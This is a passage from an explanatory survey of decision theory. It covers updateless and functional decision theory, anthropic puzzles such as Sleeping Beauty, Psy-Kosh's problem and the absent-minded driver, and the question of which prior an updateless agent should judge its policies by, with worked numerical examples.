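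That answer treats existence as settled before the agent starts to compare policies. HonoreDB replies that the same reasoning would lead people to take both boxes whenever they can see the million. But an agent facing open boxes might have seen an empty one, and its policy covers that observation, whereas no policy covers not existing, because an agent that does not exist observes nothing. An updateless agent can therefore judge policies by the credences it actually had at its first moment, when it was certain of its existence and still uncertain about the boxes. It will take one box in the open-box problem, but it has no reason to choose a policy for the sake of having been created. A theorist who prefers an ur-prior, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all, will reject this approach because the agent's existence is itself evidence.

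### A father who faced the same choice

In *Procreation*, a case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a person is deciding whether to have children, which is certain to make their life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, they probably would not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. The objection that the creator was a poor predictor does not apply here, because the father carried out the same calculation and no one had to predict anything. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case.

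In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000, a life with children at $100,000 and non-existence at $0.

| | Has children | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agent's estimate | 0.99 × 100,000 = $99,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 |
| CDT agent's estimate | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Heighn considers the comparison unfair, because only the FDT agent has a father whose choice depended on the agent's own theory. In a revised version, *Procreation\**, every agent's father followed the same decision procedure as the agent. FDT agents then live miserably, while CDT agents almost certainly never exist, which Heighn counts as a win for FDT.

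One of Heighn's readers objects that the person making the choice already exists. The reader argues that the result is a win only for someone who cares how many branches of reality contain them, which is arguably a matter of preference. The reader is right that the verdict depends on the value of non-existence, which no decision theory supplies. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* goes further and argues, as causal theorists often do, that doing better on average does not make a choice rational. Schwarz similarly argues that a person who is being blackmailed cannot choose not to have been blackmailed.

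### Whether the agent can be in the problem at all

If the father's choice and the child's are certain to match, a child cannot both exist and decline to have children. Demski has proposed a way to test whether a given agent can consistently be put into a problem as described.

Demski defines a decision procedure as a function that takes a state of belief and a list of available actions and returns an action. A decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a course of events, possibly with some randomness. The problem may call the procedure more than once, as it must if someone predicts the agent, but it has no access to the procedure's code. To test whether a problem is calibrated for a procedure, we put the procedure into the problem, work out what happens, and compare this with the beliefs the problem assigns to the agent. The problem is calibrated if the agent's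 credences after each observation match the true probabilities given that observation. If the problem is not calibrated for a theory's procedure, a bad result there does not count against the theory.

The smoking lesion fails this test for CDT agents. In the story, smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But CDT agents smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so an agent that knows it follows CDT cannot believe the statistics apply to agents like itself. The open-box problem passes because its predictor can apply the same rule to any agent.

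The Prometheus problem also passes, provided that Prometheus sometimes makes mistakes. From 10,000 blueprints for one-boxers and 10,000 for two-boxers, he creates about 9,900 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers. All of them are correct to believe that they exist and that both boxes are full. Demski compares procedures by their average utility in a problem, which gives one-boxers $990,000 and two-boxers $10,010. But this average includes cases in which the agent is never created, and the problem statement has to specify their value. If the problem starts after the agent's creation, every agent gets to choose and two-boxers average $1,001,000. Calibration does not determine which version to use, and Demski acknowledges that the problem does not specify an updateless agent's prior either.

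If Prometheus never makes mistakes, no two-boxers exist, so nobody ever receives the $1,001,000. It is therefore odd to criticise one-boxers for not getting it.

Demski's definitions also help with the dispute over *Procreation*. In Schwarz's version, the father follows FDT whatever the child follows, so the child's procedure runs only once, and any child has a 0.99 probability of existing. Declining brings an average of $990,000, while following FDT brings $99,000. In Heighn's version, the child's procedure runs twice, first for the father and then for the child, and declining brings an average of only $10,000. By this measure, Schwarz's case counts against FDT and Heighn's counts in its favour.

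Heighn argues that FDT agents choose the best option available to them, since they cannot decline unless their father declined too. Causal theorists defended Rachel in the same way when she took both boxes and said that the million was never available to her. A defender of FDT who rejects that argument in Newcomb's problem can hardly rely on it here.

### What a choice can bring about

Causal theorists think that one-boxing for Prometheus confuses learning about the world with changing it. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow tests the causal view on agents with foreknowledge, which is knowledge of a future event caused by the event itself. In one example, Santa has left one gift for the agent and one for the agent's sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and the agent has a decorative sticker to put on either gift. An oracle who sees the future as other people see the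 present reports that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy.

Putting the sticker on one's own gift would be excellent news, but Gallow holds that it would achieve nothing, because the sticker has no effect on what Santa packed. Gallow does not hold the oracle's report fixed, even though it came before the choice. Holding it fixed would imply that, with the sticker on the other gift, Santa must have packed the gifts the other way round. Gallow argues that the agent's choice helped to cause the report and therefore belongs to its own causal past, so one cannot hold all of that past fixed while supposing that the choice was different. The agent should instead treat its choice as independent of what came before, and then ask what would follow.

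Gallow suggests checking such intuitions by considering what a better-informed friend would see. Suppose two boxes hold $100 each if a predictor expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 each if the predictor expected it to take the right one. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 for the left box. A friend who could see inside both boxes would see the agent pay for the left box when the right box held the same amount for free.

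Someone watching the Prometheus problem sees a living agent give up $1,000 for the sake of a creation that has already happened, and the agent knows this too. Its knowledge that it exists comes from past events, so it is not foreknowledge in Gallow's sense, but the point about control still applies. Knowing what Prometheus predicted gives the agent no power over the prediction.

The friend's view is decisive only if having more information always puts someone in a better position to judge a choice. Updateless theorists deny this, and they must also deny it in the counterfactual mugging, where a friend who had seen the coin land tails would tell the agent to keep its $100. An agent whose prior treats its own existence as uncertain can accept every fact the friend points out and still take one box. To change the agent's mind, the causal theorist would have to show that the agent should not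 use that prior.

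## Choosing without knowing which agent one is

An agent can be certain that it exists without knowing which agent it is. If someone switches on twenty copies of a program in twenty identical rooms, each copy may know everything about the set-up except which room it is in. An agent that forgets its past may not know what time it is, and an agent that suspects a predictor of simulating it may not know whether it is real. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and they call reasoning from one's own existence or position "anthropic".

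An agent that doesn't know which of several candidates it is can assign a probability to being each one and compare acts using those probabilities. Alternatively, it can pick the policy that would be best if all the candidates followed it, without assigning these probabilities. The updateless rule takes the second approach, because it uses the probability of each world but not the probability of being a particular agent in it. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post that sets out a simplified UDT, applies the rule to groups by using one policy for all their members.

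### Ten people and a coin

The two methods can conflict even when nobody is copied or loses their memory. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised the standard example, and *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?* presents this version. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, nine of them become deciders, and if it lands heads, only one does, chosen at random. Each person learns whether they are a decider but not how many other deciders there are, and each decider then answers yes or no.

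| Answers | Donation on tails | Donation on heads |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $1,000 | $100 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | $0 | cannot happen |

If the ten people could plan together beforehand, they would value saying yes at 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550 and saying no at $700, so they would agree to say no.

Now suppose one of them learns that she is a decider. This had a probability of 0.9 on tails and 0.1 on heads, so her credence in tails rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She now values saying yes at 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910 and wants to say yes. Every other decider can reason the same way. If they all say yes, the charity receives an average of $550 when it could have had $700.

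Her credence of 0.9 seems correct. If the game were repeated many times, nine tenths of the deciders would be in games where the coin landed tails. One commenter explains why this accuracy doesn't help the charity. Whichever way the coin lands, nine of the ten people will guess it correctly from whether they are deciders. But on heads, the one who guesses wrongly is the only decider. So although each person is right 90% of the time, the deciders as a group are right only half the time.

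Several commenters therefore keep the credence and change how they calculate what an answer achieves. If nine deciders share the credit for a donation on tails, answering yes is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 to each decider, and answering no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These figures are one fifth of $550 and $700. The decider's credence in tails went up because tails produces more deciders, and dividing the donation by the number of deciders cancels this effect.

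An updateful CDT agent can avoid the mistake in another way, because it treats the other deciders' answers as fixed. If it expects the others to say no, saying yes would cause a disagreement on tails, so yes is worth only 0.1 × 100 = $10 and no is worth $700. If it expects the others to say yes, yes is worth $910 and no is worth 0.1 × 700 = $70. In both cases no decider gains by changing their answer alone, so both answers are stable. Ten people who agreed beforehand to say no will keep to it, but ten new agents with no chance to confer could settle on yes.

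An EDT agent treats its own answer as evidence that similar deciders will answer the same way. It therefore compares the full $910 with $700 and answers "yes." The policy method gives the answer "no" without any of these adjustments.

*Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* contains a puzzle by Yudkowsky about copies and Psy-Kosh's response to it. In one version of the puzzle, an agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If a coin lands heads, 18 copies of the agent wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. The copies in green rooms may jointly accept a bet that creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Before the experiment, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip. A copy that wakes in a green room has credence 0.9 in heads and values the bet at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

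Yudkowsky concluded that agents would rewrite themselves so as not to update on which copy they are. He reports that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on anthropic reasoning, suggested dividing responsibility among the copies. The bet is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips to each copy, so they refuse it. Psy-Kosh replaced the copies and rooms with twenty ordinary people who draw marbles from a bucket. The numbers stayed the same, so if the puzzle was an argument against updating, it was also an argument against updating on ordinary evidence. Psy-Kosh was right that copying doesn't cause the problem. But the example shows only that an agent goes wrong if it uses the credence of 0.9 and also treats itself as fully responsible for a decision it shares with others. It doesn't show that the credence is wrong, because people who use it for a bet that affects only themselves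 will do well.

*SUDT* has a more extreme version. Omega gathers a million people and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, it asks all of them to choose H or T, and the world survives only if they all choose H. On tails, it asks one person at random, and the world survives only if that person chooses T. Anyone Omega asks should be about 99.9% sure of heads. If everyone acts on that and chooses H, the world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, compared with 999 in 1,000 if everyone chooses T. The post calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging". People choose T for the sake of worlds that have become very improbable, whereas the agent in the ordinary counterfactual mugging pays for the sake of a world it has ruled out.

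### The absent-minded driver

The same conflict can arise for one person at two times. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) imagined a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the motorway leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

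Since he can't tell the exits apart, he needs a single rule for both. Suppose he continues with probability p whenever he reaches an exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1.

He sets off with this plan and reaches an exit. He was sure to reach the first exit and had a probability of 2/3 of reaching the second. If he divides his credence in proportion to these expected visits, he gives 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. He then reconsiders p, assuming that his new value will apply at this exit and at any later one. From the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighted by his credences,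 this comes to

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while his original plan now scores only 1.6. He therefore wants to switch to 1/3, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and be unsure which it was. A driver who used 1/3 from the start would average only 1. (If he also lets his credence change with p, he prefers a value of about 0.53, which is still not the best plan.)

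Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver claims more control than he has. At an exit, he decides only what to do at that exit. If he is at the second, his choice at the first is already made, and if he is at the first, he will make a separate choice at the second. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask whether he would gain by doing something different at this one.

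Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he continues now and this is the first exit, he gets home with probability 1/3 and ends up at the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If this is the second exit, continuing is worth 1. His two options are then worth

continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. With any other value of p, he would have a reason to change it. If he expected to use a lower value, continuing would look better than leaving, and if he expected to use a higher one, leaving would look better.

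The reply works for a driver who follows CDT, because he can treat his choice at the other exit as unaffected by what he does now. An EDT driver will find it less convincing, because what he does now is strong evidence of what he does at an exit that looks the same. Like the CDT deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem, the CDT driver avoids the error by leaving the other choices out of his calculation. A policy-based driver includes both choices, but he never assigns a credence to being at the first exit, so he follows the plan he made in the bar.

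### Two ways to count observers

The driver set his credences by counting expected visits, but other methods are possible. The Sleeping Beauty problem is the usual test case for them. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin lands heads, they do not wake her again. If it lands tails, they use a drug to erase her memory of Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

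*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the two main answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Sleeping Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each world, then reasons as if she were chosen at random from the observers in that world who belong to her reference class, the group she counts as relevantly like herself. She gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails on Monday and 1/4 to tails on Tuesday. People who give this answer are called halfers.

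Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were a random observer from all those who might exist, given what she knows. The three possible awakenings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails) are then equally likely, so she assigns heads a probability of 1/3. People who give this answer are called thirders. Repeating the experiment many times would not settle the dispute, because heads would come up in half of the experiments but only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

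These credences don't determine how she should bet. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, the experimenters offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants to make as much money as possible over the whole experiment. If she always buys at a price of x, she makes 1 − x twice on tails and loses x once on heads. Before the experiment, this policy is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

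so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. When she wakes, the highest price she will pay depends on both her credences and her decision theory:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| EDT | £2/3 | £4/5 |

A CDT agent counts only the coupon in front of it. An EDT agent also counts the other coupon it would buy on tails, because it expects to choose the same way both times. Armstrong notes that an evidential halfer and a causial thirder generally make the same decisions, and here both set the best maximum price for the coupon. The evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and again in her winnings. If the coupon costs 75 pence, she buys it and loses an average of 12.5 pence per experiment. The causal halfer never counts the second awakening, so she turns down some coupons that would make her money on average.

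The evidential thirder makes the same mistake as the decider who valued yes at $910. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that this does not show that EDT agents should reject thirding, because thirding has its own justification as a view about evidence, and credences need not fit an agent's decision theory. This is a fair defence of the credence, but the agent still has a policy that it would have paid to avoid before the experiment.

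### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong proposes to find the right decision without first settling the probabilities. His anthropic decision theory, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agent's utility function and the fact that the copies are identical. He defends its results for identical copies with three assumptions, in decreasing order of how intuitive he finds them:

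- **Consistency over time.** An agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences.
- **Irrelevant outside details.** If identical agents face the same choices with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide in the same way, however the two situations came about.
- **Irrelevant inside details.** If two situations allow the same joint decisions and give each agent the same utility from each of them, the agents should decide in the same way in both.

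The consistency assumption is enough to settle the choice of an ordinary Beauty who cares about the total winnings. On Sunday, she wants her later selves to buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound, so she commits them to it.

The assumption about outside details is for agents who had no Sunday on which to make a commitment. In the incubator version, a machine tosses a coin and creates one Beauty on heads or two on tails, in identical rooms. Armstrong argues that the lack of an earlier Beauty makes no difference, because a Beauty who had forgotten her life before Monday should not pay to have those memories back just to help her decide. He concludes that the created Beauties should choose as if an original Beauty had made a commitment for them. A causal theorist need not accept this, because an imaginary commitment, unlike a real one, cannot affect what happens.

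Only selfish agents need the assumption about inside details. Two selfish copies have different preferences, even if both would say "everything to me", because each wants the money for itself. An earlier self therefore cannot simply commit them to a common goal. Armstrong admits that a causal theorist could object to the assumption about inside details too, because it lets the copies take into account that their decisions will match.

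The price that Beauty should pay depends on her values. Call the two possible copies Beauty and Snow White. On tails both exist, and on heads only one does, with equal chances for each. Seen from Beauty's side, buying at price x has these results:

| What Beauty values | Heads, Beauty exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
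| Average wellbeing of the copies | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, as one physical body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, as whoever has her mind | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

The probabilities of the three cases are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A physically selfish Beauty values the coupon at −x/4 + 0 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − 3x/4, which is positive when x is below 2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever copy exists on heads, because that copy has her mind. She values the coupon at −x/4 − x/4 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − x, which is positive when x is below 1/2. Both Beauties agree about the probabilities and want money only for themselves, but they pay different prices because they disagree about whether Snow White counts as "herself" when only Snow White exists.

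For an agent that cares about average wellbeing, the price also depends on how many other people there are. If Beauty averages over her copies and n other people, the highest price she should pay is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n) pounds. This is 50 pence if there are no other people, about 65 pence if there are 10 and close to 67 pence if there are 1,000. Halfers face a similar difficulty, because their credences change with the reference class they choose. Armstrong treats this dependence as a feature of average utilitarianism rather than a puzzle about probability.

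The method also explains very large bets. In Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, two theories of physics are equally well supported, but one implies a vastly larger universe. Suppose the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion of them. As a thirder, the philosopher is almost certain that the large universe is real before anyone does an experiment. Under anthropic decision theory, a psychologically selfish philosopher bets at even odds because he doesn't care about other philosophers' winnings. One who values total wellbeing will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if the large universe is real, a trillion trillion people will win the same bet. He can accept these extreme odds without claiming to know, ahead of the physicists, which theory is true.

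For agents that are not exact copies, Armstrong introduces linkings, which are restrictions on what the agents might jointly decide. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who believe "we will both choose the same" will both cooperate, so that linking is self-confirming. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming, because players who believe it will both defect and so make the same choice. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given that linking.

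For example, suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence extra. They can still be sure of deciding alike if the price is below 2/3 of a pound or more than 5 pence above that, so they can cooperate at those prices. However, several self-confirming linkings may exist that favour different agents. Choosing between them is a negotiation, and Armstrong says the theory is incomplete until someone adds a fair way to divide the gains.

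### An agent that might be a simulation

An updateful agent can sometimes arrive at the updateless choice by taking seriously the possibility that it is not the real agent. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor works by running a simulation, and that the agent gives a credence of 0.5 to being in it. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

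0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500,

and a CDT agent takes one box. Any credence above about 0.1% of being the simulation would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to the counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating the agent being asked for $100. An agent that Omega asks is then equally likely to be the real one on tails or the simulated one on heads. It values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, as an updateless agent does.

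Not knowing whether it is real or simulated can even lead a CDT agent to take one box when both are open. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates the agent looking at a full second box, and puts $1 million in the real one only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 behind. If an agent that plans to take both boxes sees the million, it can infer that it is the simulation, because the real box would be empty. It can then cause its real counterpart to receive the million by taking only one box, so it abandons its plan. An agent that plans to take one box has no such reason to change its plan.

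The credences still matter when the two prizes are closer in size. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and on heads fills the box at random without simulating anyone. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Both take one box if the large prize is a million dollars. If it is only $2,500, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875 under the prior, and two-boxing 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. The causal thirder still takes one box, because 1/3 × 2,500 is more than 2/3 × 1,000, but the causal halfer takes both, because 1/4 × 2,500 is less than 3/4 × 1,000.

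Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if things depend on the agent's policy only through exact copies of the agent, a causal thirder who expects to follow the best policy never has a reason to depart from it. The driver who continues with probability 2/3 is an example. The later paper extends this to any predictor whose response changes smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. It shows that an agent can always find credences about being simulated, or about being the things that depend on its policy, that make the best policy stable.

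A stable policy can still be a bad one. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice with a memory-erasing drug in between, and whose choices depend on Dorothea's policy. Dorothea can think of Theodora as simulating her three times before each decision, so her credence that she is in a simulation is 6/7. Three policies are then stable: never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36 and cooperating with probability 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy of all, worth about 2.19, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst, worth about 1.68. A causal agent that expected to follow the worst policy would see no gain from changing any single choice, whereas an updateless agent would compare the policies and choose the best.

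The credences are also somewhat arbitrary. Dorothea could equally well imagine that Theodora runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores it. Her credence that she is being simulated would rise to 8/9, but the same policies would be stable. She is choosing beliefs that support a good policy, and a causal theorist can reasonably ask what evidence she has that anyone is simulating her.

A newly created agent may have good evidence that nobody is simulating it. Its creator may have predicted its behaviour by proving something about its code or by looking at how similar agents behaved, and neither method requires a simulation with experiences like the agent's. The agent may also see something that distinguishes it from others that reason the same way. For example, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma who is wearing red shoes knows that it isn't its twin in blue shoes. CDT then recommends defecting,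 because the player can no longer suppose that its choice is the twin's choice. The paper considers a bolder view, on which an agent should identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction in someone's mind. This would restore the updateless choice, but few causal theorists would agree that they might be a prediction.

In some problems, no reasonable self-locating credences are enough. The paper proves that this can happen when a predictor's response jumps, for example if it treats an agent that is certain to take one box quite differently from one that is 99.9999% likely to. In at least one such problem, the best policy is unstable under any theory that gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that cannot occur. The positive results also require the agent and everything that depends on its policy to randomise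 independently each time they act.

The simulation argument also requires the agent to care about more than itself. A simulated agent that takes one box earns a million dollars for someone else and may cease to exist a moment later. If it cares only about itself, the money gives it no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Values that refer to oneself

Selfishness causes trouble for updateless agents as well. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai objects that UDT assumes away indexical values, meaning values that refer to "me", "here" or "now". The agent's utility function takes a world as input and returns a number. Suppose a world contains two copies of the agent, and only the copy in the left-hand room receives a prize. The function must give that world the same value whichever copy uses it, although two selfish people in those rooms would judge the world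 very differently. Humans seem to have selfish values of this kind, so UDT appears to leave out much of what they want.

A natural reply is to replace "me" with a name. *Outlawing anthropics*, a post about Yudkowsky's coloured rooms, suggests imagining that each copy has a number tattooed on it, so that an agent's utility function can refer to "the agent with number 7". The function then takes only a world as input, as UDT requires. But agents 7 and 8 now have different utility functions, so they no longer run the same program with the same goals, and choosing one policy for both becomes a bargaining problem. If the agents can't see their own numbers, each is also uncertain about its values.

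Another reply is that selfish values would not last. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cares about its own future and knows it will be copied expects to become both copies. It would therefore rewrite itself so that the copies care about each other. Armstrong likewise thinks that agents able to change their definition of selfishness will want to do so. One commenter under *SUDT* asks how an agent could coherently want each future copy to care only about that copy. Others answer that an agent might value being selfish, or might prefer to let its future selves follow their own preferences.

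Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to agents that exist before the copying. Two Beauties created by the incubator never had a shared past self that cared about both of them, and their history gives neither a reason to care about the other. Armstrong's assumption about outside details doesn't help, because his consistency assumption excludes copies with different preferences. The selfish Beauties have to rely on the assumption about inside details, which he finds the least intuitive of the three.

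*SUDT* argues instead that values are part of the problem and that a decision theory should not correct them. Someone who truly doesn't care what happens in worlds they are not in can give all those worlds the same utility. In the counterfactual mugging, such a person refuses to pay, because the $10,000 would go to someone in a world where the coin landed differently. UDT with these utilities gives the same answer as updating. The dispute over whether to update may therefore be partly about values, as Wei Dai also suggests when he says that UDT turns different approaches to anthropic reasoning into different preferences.

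But the author points out that this translation fails when the agent's choice determines whether it exists. The best policy then depends partly on the utility the agent gives to worlds without it, as in the Prometheus problem. An agent that updates on its existence never needs that utility, so the translation can't supply it. A selfish agent that wants to follow UDT has to get it from somewhere else, and also has to decide which person in each world counts as itself. Wei Dai asks where such preferences are supposed to come from. The replies show how UDT can use them once an agent has them, but don't explain where an agent that has only just come into existence would get them.

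## Which prior the agent should judge its policies by

An updateless agent needs a prior as well as a utility function, and UDT supplies neither. CDT and EDT agents use only the credences they have when they choose, but an updateless agent can't apply its rule until it knows which probabilities to go back to. Demski, who defends UDT, considers this a real drawback of the theory. The rule finds the best policy for any problem that comes with a prior, but outside textbooks the agent has to supply the prior itself. He thinks the drawback is minor for an agent whose design already includes a prior, as in many mathematical models of learning.

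Textbook examples hide the difficulty of choosing a prior because they supply one. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent knows that the coin landed tails, but readers assume even odds because the story calls the coin fair. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives the two outcomes equal weight "by assumption". In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski says the simplest way to picture this assumption is that the agent is born with the right prior and immediately faces the problem. He then asks how the agent could have acquired that prior.

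### How far the coin problem depends on the prior

Let h be the prior probability of heads. Paying Omega $100 on tails, in return for $10,000 on heads, is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100.

This is positive when h is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. A prior of one half is far above the threshold, but a prior that already contains information about the coin may not be.

Suppose someone tosses the coin before the agent exists, and the agent's designer glimpses the result and builds the agent already 99.5% sure of tails. With h, the probability of heads, at 0.005, paying is worth $50 − $99.50 = −$49.50, so the agent refuses. If the same agent judges its policies from an even ur-prior, paying is worth $4,950, so it pays. It treats the designer's glimpse as one more observation, which it ignores when it compares policies.

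The result therefore depends on whether information is built into the prior or observed later. If the agent scores policies by its first credences, it ignores what it learns through a camera but not what the designer wrote into its code. If the designer had switched it on with even credences and shown it the same glimpse a second later, it would have paid. An updateless agent of this kind therefore has a dividing line at the moment of its creation, much like the one Yudkowsky criticised in CDT.

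### Six candidates

Meacham's cohesive decision theory scores policies by the agent's "initial credences". In a footnote, he offers three readings of that phrase, and a variant of his theory uses a fourth.

Read literally, the prior is **the agent's first credences**. If the agent is a program, its designer may be able to read these credences from the code. Meacham finds this reading uncomfortable, because using an agent's first credences seems as arbitrary as using its last. The reading is also hard to apply to people, since nobody can say when a baby first has credences or what they are.

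Meacham prefers to use an **ur-prior**, which assumes no evidence and so doesn't depend on what a designer happened to write. Objective Bayesians think there is one ur-prior for everyone. Subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ones, so two agents with the same evidence might still disagree about whether to pay Omega. A shared ur-prior would also let agents coordinate. Meacham describes a rule that has every possible agent do its part in the joint policy that is best according to the objective ur-prior. Without a shared ur-prior, someone would have to decide whose prior to use.

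An agent with no evidence would give most of its probability to worlds where it never meets Omega. This doesn't affect its choice, because a policy of paying makes no difference in those worlds. The agent pays if a world with Omega and heads is more than a hundredth as probable as a world with Omega and tails. A harder problem is that philosophers don't agree on what an ur-prior is. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* finds that theories of learning based on ur-priors use different versions of them, which solve different problems.

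**An ideal subject's credences.** Dennis Whitcomb suggested to Meacham that the agent could use the initial credences of an ideal subject in its situation. On a natural reading, the ideal subject has the same evidence but makes no mistakes in interpreting it. Suppose the designer's glimpse justified only 90% confidence in tails, and 99.5% was an error. The ideal subject would give heads 10%, so paying would be worth $910.

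**The agent's present estimate of its first credences.** An agent that can't inspect its first credences can average over what they might have been. Meacham shows that the resulting rule, like CDT and EDT, depends only on the agent's present credences, present utilities and options. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that it started out 99.5% sure of tails, and 20% confident that it started out 50% sure of each side. Its average first credence in heads is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.104. It therefore pays, even though it thinks its first credences probably favoured refusing, and it would still pay if it gave only a 1% chance to having started out even.

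A comment under Wei Dai's post proposes using the designer's beliefs, so that the agent does what its creator would want. This proposal needs to specify a time, because the designer thought heads and tails equally likely before the toss but was 99.5% sure of tails after the glimpse.

**The agent's beliefs on the day it adopts the theory.** An agent may begin with some other decision theory and switch later. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, suggests that people who want to follow UDT use a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they adopt it. Such a person would refuse to pay over a coin flip whose result they had already seen, but would pay over future flips.

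| Prior | Credence in heads | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credences | 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| Even ur-prior | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
| Ideal subject, 90% sure of tails | 10% | $910 | Pay |
| Present estimate of first credences | 10.4% | $950.40 | Pay |
| Designer's beliefs before the toss | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
| Designer's beliefs after the glimpse | 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuse |
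| Beliefs at adoption, after seeing tails | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

To the objection that it isn't reasonable for an agent to act on credences it no longer has, Meacham replies that this is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the objector has assumed the standard theory. If it means following cohesive decision theory, then an agent that follows that theory is acting reasonably by its current credences too. He thinks we have reason to accept cohesive decision theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers. The same test could help us choose between priors, but someone who picks a prior because it makes the agent pay Omega can't then use that prior to argue that paying is right.

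Checking which prior makes agents most successful doesn't settle the matter either. A comment under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* points out that the more probability an agent's prior gives to an environment, the better the agent does there. Comparing success across environments requires weighting them, and those weights are another prior.

### An agent that starts out knowing what the boxes hold

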